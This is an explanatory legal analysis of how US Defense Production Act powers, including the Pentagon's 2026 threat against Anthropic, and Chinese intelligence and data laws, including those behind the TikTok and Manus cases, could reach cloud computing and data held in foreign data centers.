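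- require a company to perform a contract that promotes the national defense before its other contracts;
- require "any person he finds to be capable" of performing such a contract to accept it;
- allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defense.

The allocation power lets the government decide who gets something and how much. The government used it during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. Congress added "services" to the power in 1991, which helps the government if it wants computing time, because renting out chips is a service.

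The act defines "national defense" broadly to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, military aid to other countries and the protection of critical infrastructure. A contract to run the Pentagon's AI models would very probably qualify. The government could order the American parent of the Malaysian data center to do the work, but it couldn't use Title I to stop the company's engineers from resigning, because the act excludes employment contracts.

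Title I lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is "scarce and critical" and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without significantly disrupting normal distribution and causing hardship. In March 2020 Trump made both findings for medical supplies in a single sentence. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute requires them only for general control of the civilian market. Under that wording, the Pentagon could prioritize one computing contract without the findings, but would need them to ration AI chips across the industry.

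A 2012 executive order also limits the priority and allocation powers to supporting programs that a cabinet secretary has found in writing to be necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The secretary of defense makes that finding for military programs. The order gives the commerce secretary these powers over most industrial goods and services, which would include computing.

The Commerce Department's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* regulations set the procedures for placing, accepting and performing rated orders. The Pentagon routinely uses such orders, including for software, but allocation is much rarer. In April 2020 FEMA used allocation to keep N95s and some other protective equipment from leaving the United States without its approval, with exceptions. That order applied to masks in the United States, while the reported request to 3M concerned masks in Singapore.

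### Penalties, prices and immunity

A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime, but the maximum punishment under section 4513 of title 50 is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A large cloud company could easily afford the fine, so its managers would care more about the possible prison term.

The government's stronger remedy is an injunction, a court order to comply. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, a judge who finds that a company has violated the act, or is about to, must grant an injunction or another suitable order, and the government does not have to post a bond. A company that disobeyed the order could face much larger fines for contempt of court.

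The act also makes it less costly for a company to comply. The company gets paid, though it may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. It is also immune from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protects a supplier from claims by customers whose orders it has to delay. In 1976 a federal appeals court excused the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late, after officials had informally pressed it to put Vietnam War orders first.

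The immunity would be less useful in Malaysia. If the American parent moved the AI developer's chips to a Pentagon job, the developer could sue the Malaysian subsidiary, which signed the contract, in a Malaysian court. That court would apply Malaysian law and would have no duty to recognize an immunity created by Congress. The subsidiary might have to pay damages for a breach that its parent had forced.

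### The clause on territory

Section 4562 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title makes the Defense Production Act "applicable to the United States, its Territories and possessions, and the District of Columbia". That sentence has been in the act since 1950 and makes no exception for American companies' property abroad.

By contrast, two of the act's definitions would fit a data center anywhere. "Facilities" covers "all types of buildings, structures, or other improvements to real property", except farms, places of worship and private homes, and it includes services relating to a building's use. The definition therefore includes both the data center and the running of its machines. The chips could count as "materials", which include products and components.

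The act defines a "domestic source" as a company that "performs in the United States or Canada substantially all" of the research, engineering and production required for a government contract involving critical components or technology. Every other company is a "foreign source". These terms matter mainly in the parts of the act under which the government gives financial help to American industry. The priority power in Title I extends to any capable "person", including a corporation, whether or not it is a domestic source.

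How the clause affects a data center abroad therefore depends on how the government writes its order. The government could order the use of particular machines in Malaysia, or it could give the parent company a contract and leave the company to find the machines.

### An order to use the machines in Malaysia

If the commerce secretary ordered the American parent to allocate 5,000 chips at the Malaysian site to the Pentagon for six months, the order would require the use of a building and equipment outside the United States. Section 4562 doesn't extend the act to them.

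The government could reply that the act would be operating entirely within the United States, because the order bound only the parent company in Seattle, whose engineers would reassign the chips from there. But almost every American multinational has its headquarters in the United States, so this reading would let the president allocate their factories anywhere in the world, and the clause would exclude very little.

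The presumption against extraterritoriality also works against the government. For an allocation order, a court would probably treat the allocated facility as the focus of the provision, and that facility is in Malaysia. In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress covered American companies' conduct abroad with the phrase "United States persons, wherever located". In the Defense Production Act, it listed American places instead. An order to use the Malaysian machines would very probably fail in court.

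### A contract that the parent must fill first

If the Pentagon gave the parent a rated order for the same amount of computing without naming a site, the parent would have to accept the order and perform it before other work. The order would probably survive the territorial clause, because an agency in the United States would be buying from an American company and the legal duty would fall on that company at home. 3M's account of its rated order is the best evidence that the government has already used the act this way.

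The parent would then choose where to run the job. If its American sites had spare chips, the Malaysian tenants might never notice. If every site was full, the parent would have to displace a customer, and it might displace a Malaysian tenant whose contract carried low penalties rather than a large American customer. It could also keep the Pentagon's job in the United States, which the Pentagon would probably want for secret work, and move American commercial customers to the chips in Malaysia. The AI developer in Malaysia would then lose its computing time even though no government job ran there.

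The harder case is an order too large for the parent's American sites. Commerce's regulations bar a company from accepting a delivery date it cannot meet and require it to offer the earliest date it can, so the parent might say it couldn't finish on time. The government would reply that the parent's foreign chips make it "capable" of filling the order. That would be hard to deny if the parent's engineers already assign work to machines in Malaysia. The parent would have a better answer if a subsidiary owned the chips and its own staff ran them.

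A judge might also see such an order as a way around section 4562, because the government would have chosen a quantity that the parent could supply only from abroad. But companies often import goods to fill government contracts, and the act doesn't require the supplier of a rated order to make everything in the United States. The government would have the better argument if it had bought what it needed and let the parent decide how to supply it, but not if officials had privately told the parent which foreign customers to cut off.

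No court appears to have decided how section 4562 applies to either kind of order. 3M accepted an agreement it had helped to negotiate, so it had no reason to sue. Most companies that receive rated orders get their normal price and immunity from lawsuits, so they have little reason to challenge the orders. The Pentagon doesn't seem to assume that its priority ratings bind foreign suppliers. It has signed arrangements with more than a dozen countries under which each government asks its own companies to give the other's defense orders priority.

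### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to change the terms on which the AI company Anthropic sold it the Claude models. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports that on February 24 Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that he would invoke the act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

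Anthropic was already selling Claude to the Pentagon, so the dispute was over whether the government can use the act to dictate what a company sells and on what terms, not over whether its orders get priority. Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on whether the government demands an existing product or a new one.

If Hegseth wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, he could argue that the product hadn't changed, since its weights and abilities would be identical. He could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that its usage rules are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Under Commerce's regulations, a company may normally reject a rated order for a service it does not perform, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular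 terms of sale, but Commerce can direct otherwise. Charlie Bullock, another analyst of the act, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein saw a slight advantage for the government because the allocation language is broad.

An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest court, argues that if Congress wants companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily supply, it should say so clearly. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the opposite view. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes the "development" of critical technology. Anthropic might also have a free-speech defense if courts treat training decisions as expression, which is unsettled.

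Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request, saying Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The Pentagon would start from a stronger position, because the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, while the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion.

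Hegseth's deadline passed without an order under the act. He instead treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which Rozenshtein found hard to reconcile with the idea that the company's technology was essential to national defense. Baker has observed that merely having a power can be enough to get results "without invoking the law", as 3M's quick settlement also suggests.

An operator would have a weaker defense than Anthropic, because its business is renting out chips. It could object to an order to write new software for the Pentagon or to copy a tenant's model weights, since it sells neither service. It could also argue about terms, for example if its standard contract prohibits weapons work. But if the order were simply for computing time, the operator could hardly claim that it doesn't sell that.

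### The limit on acting without a statute

A president who found the act too narrow might try to proceed without it. The main obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman that power.

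The Defense Production Act, then less than two years old, included a procedure for requisitioning property. Truman's lawyers called it too cumbersome for the crisis and did not rely on it. Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953, so under today's act the government can direct a company's output but cannot take over its business.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the steel case has become the standard test of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action goes against Congress's will. An order to use machines in Malaysia would fall into either the second or the third category. The government would argue that section 4562 limits only the Defense Production Act and leaves the president's other powers alone. The parent company would argue that Congress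 considered how far this kind of compulsion should reach and chose not to extend it abroad. A similar argument succeeded in the steel case in 1952, when the justices stressed that Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes.

The government would have one argument that Truman lacked. Jackson was willing to give presidents more latitude to use military force against the outside world than to use it at home, and a data center in Malaysia is outside the country. But Jackson was writing about command of the armed forces. An order to an American company about its own customers in a friendly country is very different from a military command, and the parent company would be a private owner in the United States, like the steel companies. That would leave the president with IEEPA's power to "direct and compel", which has the weaknesses already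 described.

### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the act is temporary. Its main powers lapsed after September 30, 2025, and Congress later revived them until September 30, 2026. In September 2026, a stopgap spending law extended them again. Because stopgap laws are short-term, the powers could lapse again while Congress negotiates a longer renewal.

A lapse would end the president's power to issue new priority orders, but the government could still sue or prosecute over earlier violations. The immunity for companies that comply is permanent, so a supplier would keep its protection for work it had already prioritized.

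The longer renewal before Congress is the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, which would extend the act to September 30, 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. It would allow the president to use the priority powers only to address one of three things:

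- a national emergency that the president has declared;
- a natural disaster declared under federal disaster law;
- a public health emergency determined by the health secretary.

At present the president needs only to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Under the bill, the Pentagon could no longer give a computing contract priority just because it wanted the chips sooner. The government would have to connect the contract to a national emergency, but presidents can declare emergencies so easily that the change might matter less than it appears to. None of the Title I changes that the Congressional Research Service describes would alter where the act applies.

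## TikTok's European data and China's intelligence and data laws

For several years, employees in China could open the records of TikTok's European users, although TikTok said it kept those records on servers in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is based in Beijing. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator for TikTok in the European Union, ruled that this remote access broke European privacy law and fined the company €530 million. The commission's inquiry produced an unusually detailed public argument over whether China can make a company hand over data from a server abroad.

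### Remote access as a transfer to China

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that sends personal data outside the EU must ensure the data keeps essentially the same protection. The EU has not officially found that Chinese law provides this, so TikTok relied on standard contract clauses between its Irish company and ByteDance's companies in China. Such clauses cannot bind foreign authorities such as the Chinese police, so the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that a company using them must check the foreign country's law and add safeguards where it falls short.

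The regulator treated remote access by staff in China as a transfer of data to China. Its decision covers access between July 2020 and May 2023 (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The staff used the data for work including research, content moderation, customer support and checking payments for fraud. The fine comprised €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to tell users about them. The regulator also ordered TikTok to stop the transfers unless it complied with the GDPR within six months.

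The Data Protection Commission's full decision, *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025), quotes TikTok's own assessments as part of the case against the company. In them, TikTok conceded that Chinese law falls short of European standards. Chinese agencies approve their own surveillance, the criteria tend to be unpublished, and no independent judge reviews a request beforehand. The agencies can also order a company to keep a request secret. TikTok argued that these shortcomings did not matter because Chinese authorities have no legal power to compel anyone to provide data stored outside China.

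### Where an engineer's work takes place

TikTok's main expert on this point was Ke Xu, a Chinese law professor. Xu accepted that some Chinese statutes apply to conduct abroad, such as certain crimes against China or its citizens, but argued that authority to judge such conduct does not include authority to gather evidence in another country. If Chinese officials ordered an employee in Beijing to fetch a file from Singapore, he reasoned, they would be making her act in Singapore, which would infringe Singapore's sovereignty. They would have to ask Singapore's government for the file instead.

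Section 2713 of the CLOUD Act rules out this argument against an American order. If Xu is right, Chinese authorities have less legal power over data abroad than American prosecutors.

Xu also pointed to Chinese rules on electronic evidence, which let investigators extract data online only if it is public or on computers in China. This supports his reading for the police, but less so for an intelligence agency, which may want information it will never use in a trial.

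The Irish regulator did not decide whether Xu was right. It accepted that the report addressed the risk to data while it was abroad, but found that TikTok had asked him the wrong question. When an employee in Beijing opens a file stored in Singapore, her computer processes a copy in Beijing, which Chinese authorities may be able to get without any power abroad. TikTok cited the Oxford and Collins dictionaries to argue that a temporary copy is not "storage", but the regulator thought the label made no difference.

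The same reasoning applies to the Malaysian data center if its parent company is Chinese. Any bank record that an engineer opens from headquarters passes through a computer in China. An engineer who only restarts machines or assigns them to tenants might never open a customer's file, but the administrator passwords kept at headquarters are also data in China. On Xu's reading, an agency might lawfully obtain those passwords in China but break the law by using them to log in to the Malaysian machines.

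### European data on Chinese servers

TikTok told the Data Protection Commission's inquiry for years that it did not store European users' data in China. In February 2025 it discovered that it had stored a limited amount there, and it informed the regulator in April, shortly before the decision. TikTok said it had since deleted the data (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The regulator opened a separate inquiry into this storage in July 2025.

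The discovery weakened TikTok's defense, which depended on where the data was. A customer of the Malaysian data center could face the same problem. The operator might sincerely promise to keep the bank's records in Malaysia but copy some to China by mistake, and the territorial argument would no longer protect those copies.

### The appeal

TikTok appealed, and in November 2025 it persuaded the Irish High Court to pause the ban on the transfers until the case ended, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026). TikTok had told the court that the ban would cost it $3 billion. The Irish Supreme Court ruled in TikTok's favor in April 2026, apparently in the dispute over the pause (The Irish Times' *Supreme Court finds for TikTok in dispute with Data Protection Commission* (2026)).

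On June 3, 2026, the High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the GDPR and rejected most of its 11 grounds of appeal. Mondaq's *Verify, Guarantee, Demonstrate* explains that the regulator only had to find a gap in TikTok's own assessment, and the court did not require it to examine Chinese law for itself. The judgment therefore shows that TikTok failed to prove the data was safe from Chinese demands, but not that Chinese law reaches data abroad.

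The court also told the regulator to reconsider the order to stop the transfers. The regulator was doing so by the end of June, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). The court had not yet published its separate judgment on the fine. In October the newspaper reported that TikTok's Irish company had increased the money it reserves for legal liabilities to more than €900 million (The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026)). That total may also cover other disputes.

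### The National Intelligence Law

Of the Chinese laws TikTok examined, foreign governments most often cite the National Intelligence Law, which China adopted in June 2017 and amended in 2018. It governs the Ministry of State Security and the intelligence branches of the police and the military. Five of its 32 articles matter most for a data center abroad.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
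| 7 | Every organization and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and keep secret what they learn about it. |
| 10 | Intelligence agencies may use the necessary means and channels to work in China and abroad, in accordance with law. |
| 14 | Agencies lawfully doing intelligence work may ask relevant organizations and citizens for necessary support, assistance and cooperation. |
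| 17 | Officers may, under state rules, have priority use of transport, communications equipment, premises and buildings, or requisition them. |
| 28 | Obstructing lawful intelligence work can bring a warning, detention for up to 15 days or, if it amounts to a crime, prosecution. |

Article 7 doesn't define "organization". The term clearly covers the Malaysian data center's Chinese parent, but probably not the parent's Malaysian subsidiary, because Chinese company law treats a company formed under another country's law as foreign. The article also has no equivalent of the phrase "owned or controlled" in American sanctions rules, which would expressly cover foreign subsidiaries. Still, a Chinese official could argue that the word "any" before "organization" extends the article to every company in a Chinese group.

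*Safeguarding Our Future*, a 2023 warning to businesses from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, interprets Article 7 as binding foreign companies as well as Chinese ones. But it is about companies operating in China and describes itself as a general overview, not legal analysis, so it is weak evidence that the article binds a Malaysian company in Malaysia.

The article covers citizens as well as organizations, with no exception for citizens living abroad. A Chinese technician at the Malaysian site therefore seems to have a duty to assist even if her employer has none. Malaysia could punish her for complying, and China could punish her for refusing only if she returned home or it could reach her in some other way.

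Article 10 describes what the agencies may do, and Xu argued that it gives them no power to compel anyone. That seems correct on its wording, which imposes no duty on the subsidiary or the parent. But the article makes clear that intelligence work includes work abroad, so the parent would struggle to argue that its duty to assist under Article 7 covers only operations in China.

Article 14 lets the agencies seek help from companies. Its verb for this, *yaoqiu*, can mean "request" or "require", and translators have used both. The article doesn't call for a written order, a named account or a judge's approval, all of which a CLOUD Act warrant needs. It also doesn't mention foreign subsidiaries. An agency that wanted the Malaysian bank's files would have little reason to approach the subsidiary, because it could ask the parent company, whose engineers can copy the files.

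TikTok argued that "support, assist and cooperate" does not include handing over personal data. It relied on a principle of Chinese administrative law that officials need legal authority for what they do. On that reading, Article 7 states a general duty, and an agency could use it only with more specific powers from another article or law. But TikTok admitted that the law defines none of these verbs, and the regulator found that the company had not considered whether they could cover employees helping an agency get into computers in China.

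Article 17 is the only one of the five that resembles a power to redirect equipment. Officers could use it to occupy a data center building in Shenzhen. They could perhaps also take over the servers if "communications equipment" includes them, though the drafters may have had telephones and radios in mind. Officers must return what they take when the task is finished, and pay for its use and any damage.

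Without Malaysia's consent, officers could requisition only the offices and terminals in China from which the parent runs the site, and that would not clearly authorize them to use the site's machines. The power is also limited to intelligence tasks, and training a general-purpose AI model for a state laboratory would be hard to describe as one, though the law's definitions are vague enough that officials could try.

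Article 28 punishes obstruction and does not mention refusal. A company that only refused could argue that it had obstructed nobody, but an agency could answer that a refusal blocks its work. The detention term is much shorter than the 20 years in prison possible under American sanctions law, though a Chinese manager might worry more about prosecution under other laws. Directors in Malaysia with no ties to China have less to fear from Article 28.

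### What "in accordance with law" limits

Articles 7, 10 and 14 all require intelligence work, or the help given to it, to be lawful. Article 8 also requires the work to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of individuals and organizations, and Article 19 forbids intelligence officers from infringing those interests. TikTok treated these provisions as limits on what an intelligence agency can demand.

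Chinese law could place real limits on these requests. A company could argue, as Xu does, that it requires an agency to name the legal provision behind its request, follow its approval procedure and respect foreign sovereignty. On that view, a demand for the Malaysian bank's records would be unlawful and the parent company could refuse it.

That view would be hard to enforce. Chinese law lets people complain about an agency that exceeds its powers, apply for administrative review or sue. TikTok cited these remedies but conceded that the bodies overseeing the agencies may be less independent of the government than European ones. The power to interpret statutes belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, which does not appear to have issued an interpretation of Article 7. A company therefore has a reasonable textual argument for reading "in accordance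 with law" narrowly, but it cannot test that argument in an independent court.

### Articles 2 and 35 of the Data Security Law

The Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, regulates data more directly. It defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. This definition plainly includes model weights, so China would not face the American dispute over whether a file of numbers counts as a "communication".

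Article 2 applies the law to collecting, storing, using and otherwise handling data in China. It also allows China to pursue anyone who handles data abroad in a way that harms its national security, the public interest or the rights of its citizens and organizations. This second provision covers a Malaysian subsidiary just as it would cover a company with no Chinese owner. It allows China to punish harm but does not empower Chinese agencies to demand the data.

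China has since widened a similar rule in its Cybersecurity Law. Trade-policy consultant Nigel Cory writes in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026) that since January 2026 the rule has covered any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, instead of only harm to critical systems. He thinks it could now apply to foreign cloud companies anywhere that process data related to China.

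Article 35 of China's Data Security Law lets the police and state security agencies demand data to protect national security or investigate crime. The agencies must go through strict approval procedures, and the organizations and individuals concerned must cooperate. An organization that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), and the people responsible can be fined up to 100,000 yuan. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law applies the same penalties to refusals in espionage cases.

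Article 35 does not specify where the data has to be. Because Article 2 limits most of the law to activity in China, the more natural reading is that Article 35 does not bind a Malaysian subsidiary handling data in Malaysia. It does bind the parent. The parent could argue that the law does not cover files on Malaysian machines, while an agency could argue that the parent is able to copy them to headquarters and that doing so is data handling in China.

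Neither Chinese law has an article that settles that dispute, as section 2713 does for American companies. Richardson and colleagues claim that both countries have laws compelling companies to provide data wherever it is. That is true of the American statute, but for China it depends on inferring a power that the text does not state.

### Article 36 and the American comity test

Article 36 forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without approval from the Chinese authorities. Those authorities handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. If the consequences are serious, a company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan or lose its business license.

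The CLOUD Act's comity test works in the opposite direction, since it can restrain only American orders.

| | CLOUD Act comity test | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose demand it restricts | An American one | A foreign one |
| Who decides | A judge | The Chinese authorities |
| What they must weigh | Eight listed factors, including the foreign state's interest | Treaties, or equality and mutual benefit |
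| Data it protects | That of some foreign customers, wherever stored | Any data stored in China |

If the Malaysian bank's operator is American, a judge might at least consider Malaysia's interests before enforcing a warrant. For a Chinese operator, Article 35 requires the agency to follow its approval procedure but does not require anyone to weigh Malaysian law. Article 36 would not protect the bank either, because its data is in Malaysia and the demand would come from China.

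If an American court ordered a Chinese cloud company to produce files from Shanghai, the company could also cite the Chinese penalties for violating Article 36 as a reason to cancel the order. American judges are not always persuaded by such arguments. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks had argued that Chinese law required the United States to go through the two countries' legal assistance treaty. Article 36 did not exist yet, but the conflict between the American orders and Chinese law was similar.

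Cory argues that China has deliberately created an asymmetry, restricting data leaving the country while keeping "broad and vague" powers over data that its firms hold anywhere in the world. The text of Article 36 supports the claim about data leaving China. The powers over firms' data are indeed vague, but their worldwide reach is an inference.

However, China's Global Data Security Initiative of September 2020, a political commitment, says that states should not obtain data located in other countries through companies or individuals without those countries' permission. TikTok cited the initiative as evidence of Chinese policy. Writing the initiative's rule into the Data Security Law would give the Malaysian bank roughly the protection that Article 36 gives a bank in Shanghai.

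### The opinion that Huawei commissioned

The argument about foreign subsidiaries dates to 2018, when the US Federal Communications Commission proposed barring telephone companies from spending federal subsidies on equipment from suppliers it considered a security threat. The Chinese telecommunications equipment maker Huawei submitted a declaration by Jihong Chen and Jianwei Fang, lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun.

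Chen and Fang concluded that Chinese law did not authorize the government to order Huawei to plant backdoors or spying devices in its equipment. They read the duty to assist intelligence work narrowly, stressing that it must be lawful. They also argued that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China were beyond the territorial reach of the National Intelligence Law. The international law firm Clifford Chance reviewed their declaration but cautioned that its review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

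The declaration's argument about subsidiaries is strong, because the National Intelligence Law does not expressly cover companies formed abroad. Its argument about employees is less convincing, because Article 7 binds Chinese citizens and makes no exception for those who work in another country.

The analysis by Huawei's lawyers also helps a cloud company less than an equipment maker, because it mostly addressed whether the government could make a manufacturer sabotage products that it sells to others. A cloud company still controls its machines after it sells the service, so an agency could get the data without asking anyone to build a backdoor.

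### Scholars who reject the opinion

In a 2019 rebuttal, Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, disputed the lawyers' reading of the statutes and, more fundamentally, their assumption that the statutes determine what the Chinese government can make a company do. A government that faces no effective legal challenge can exceed its written powers, so showing that a law doesn't authorize a demand doesn't show that the government won't make it.

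Jerome Cohen of New York University, who had studied Chinese law since the 1960s, similarly said Huawei could not refuse an order from the government or the Communist Party. Murray Scot Tanner, an analyst of Chinese security policy, had argued in 2017 that China's security laws were mostly defensive until the National Intelligence Law obliged citizens and companies to help gather intelligence.

Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who runs a website that translates Chinese laws, thinks foreign politicians have exaggerated Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law. He says it resembles the general calls for public cooperation in many other Chinese laws. But he doesn't think a narrow reading should reassure anyone, because companies have few ways to resist an agency that ignores it. The Communist Party can also influence companies through its own channels inside them, without relying on a statute.

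The critics' argument leaves unclear why the party-state passes so many detailed security laws if it can compel anything without a statute. One answer is that officials use statutes to divide authority among agencies and to tell companies what is expected of them. The wording may therefore affect which agency makes a demand, and how openly, without showing whether a company can safely refuse.

For the Malaysian data center, the wording of the law matters most to the staff who receive a request. A lawyer at the Chinese parent might persuade a local police bureau to drop a routine inquiry by citing foreign sovereignty and the unclear statute, but would have much less chance if the Ministry of State Security considered the request important. The law also doesn't mention foreign subsidiaries, which would help Malaysia object diplomatically, since China would have to defend a power that its statutes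 don't clearly grant.

### What is documented

No public case appears to show a Chinese company handing over data from a foreign data center because of an order under the National Intelligence Law or the Data Security Law, though several cases come close.

The strongest example involves the American video-meeting company Zoom. In December 2020 US prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, a Zoom employee in China, with disrupting online meetings that commemorated the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Many of the participants were in the United States. According to the charges, Jin was Zoom's liaison with Chinese security agencies, gave them information about users, and helped end at least four meetings by inventing violations of Zoom's terms. Zoom dismissed him and said he had shared data on fewer than ten users outside China.

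Jin has not stood trial, so the charges remain allegations, but Zoom has confirmed that some data went to the Chinese authorities. The case suggests that an agency can, with the help of a company's employee in China, use the company's remote access to get foreign users' data and stop a service abroad. Prosecutors did not say that the agency had used the National Intelligence Law.

The case also showed how a government can obtain data by controlling access to its market. China blocked Zoom in September 2019. According to the charges, Zoom's plan for regaining access included moving the data of about a million Chinese users from the United States to China, where the authorities could obtain it under ordinary domestic law.

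A case at the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia involves something closer to a data center but is weaker evidence. China paid for the building, and Huawei supplied equipment for its computer systems. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing unnamed officials, reported that the systems had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China and Huawei denied the report. If it is accurate, it shows covert copying, but not whether any company was compelled to help.

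ByteDance has confirmed one misuse of its remote access to TikTok data. In December 2022 it said that employees in China and the United States had looked at American journalists' data while trying to find the source of leaks, and it dismissed four people. The employees were acting for the company, not the government, but a government agency would want the same access.

In 2023 a former ByteDance executive, Yintao Yu, alleged in a lawsuit that Communist Party members inside the company had viewed data on Hong Kong protesters. ByteDance denied the allegation, and no court has found it to be true.

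### What the lack of cases shows

TikTok cited the absence of cases as evidence that Chinese authorities don't make such demands. The company says it has never received one. Xu and Clifford Chance, which also gave TikTok a report, each said they knew of no case in which Chinese authorities had compelled someone in China to disclose data stored abroad.

This is some evidence that such demands were not widespread, since Clifford Chance advises large companies in China, and demands on many of them would probably have led to a leak, a defector's account or an American indictment. But both were reporting to a client whose defense depended on the answer. The regulator also noted that the firm had considered only data stored abroad, so the firm's statement does not cover an agency copying European data from a laptop in Beijing.

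Secrecy also limits the evidence. Article 7 obliges people who learn of intelligence work to protect its secrets, so a company that received a demand could not lawfully announce it. TikTok's denial may be true, but outsiders would expect the same denial if it were false. American companies face gag orders too, but the public learned about the Dublin server because Microsoft could contest the warrant in court.

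Disclosures of data to Chinese authorities sometimes come to light in criminal cases. The verdict against Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist imprisoned in 2005 for sending a censorship order abroad, cited account information from Yahoo. TikTok told the Irish regulator that people prosecuted with surveillance evidence would see it in their case files. But a Malaysian bank or a European TikTok user will probably never be a defendant in China, so no case file would reveal what an agency had seen.

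The Chinese government has said it does not ask companies to provide data stored in other countries "by installing 'backdoors' or by violating local laws". This wording doesn't rule out requests that officials consider lawful, and it doesn't cover a file that a Chinese engineer has already opened at headquarters.

Cory concedes that the public evidence cannot show whether China deliberately uses its companies to collect foreign data. He thinks it matters more that the government could do so at any time without anyone outside finding out. His argument is a persuasive reason for the Malaysian bank to keep its own encryption keys, since a demand would be secret and the bank can't wait for proof of one. It is much weaker as evidence that such demands are common.

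## China's intervention in Meta's purchase of Manus

On April 27, 2026, China ordered Meta, the American owner of Facebook, to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company headquartered in Singapore. Manus sells an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. Unlike the TikTok dispute, which was about data that employees in China could open, the Manus case shows how much power Beijing claims over an AI company that has moved most of its business out of China.

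### From Beijing to Singapore

Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company founded in April 2022, developed the early version of Manus. Xiao Hong, the chief executive, still held 28% of that company in early 2025, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the case. Around 2023 the founders set up a separate company in Singapore that now runs Manus.

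Manus released its agent in March 2025 and raised $75 million that spring in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investor. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It also cut most of its Chinese staff and ended its service in China, according to media reports cited in Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes such moves as common among Chinese startups, which go abroad to raise foreign capital and to face looser rules on exports and data.

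Meta announced the purchase on December 29, 2025. The companies never disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $3 billion. On January 8, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese laws on export control, technology trade, investment abroad, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions.

### The founders' trip to Beijing

In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* attributes this account to a Financial Times report that cited three unnamed people. Both men could still travel inside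 China. Reuters could not immediately verify the account, according to Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country*.

The legal form of the restriction is also uncertain. The Wall Street Journal described it as guidance, not a formal exit ban, and on April 2 the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the situation. A formal ban would have had a legal basis, because Article 12 of China's Exit and Entry Administration Law lets government departments stop a citizen from leaving if they decide that the departure may endanger national security or interests. The distinction may have mattered little to the founders, because someone who still owned part of a Beijing company would probably not try to leave against official guidance.

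In August, after Manus announced that it was separating from Meta, the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the restriction and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, in the Hong Kong business daily 信報財經新聞, relayed that report, which again relied on unnamed sources. If this report and the earlier one are right, officials kept the founders in China until Manus was separating from Meta.

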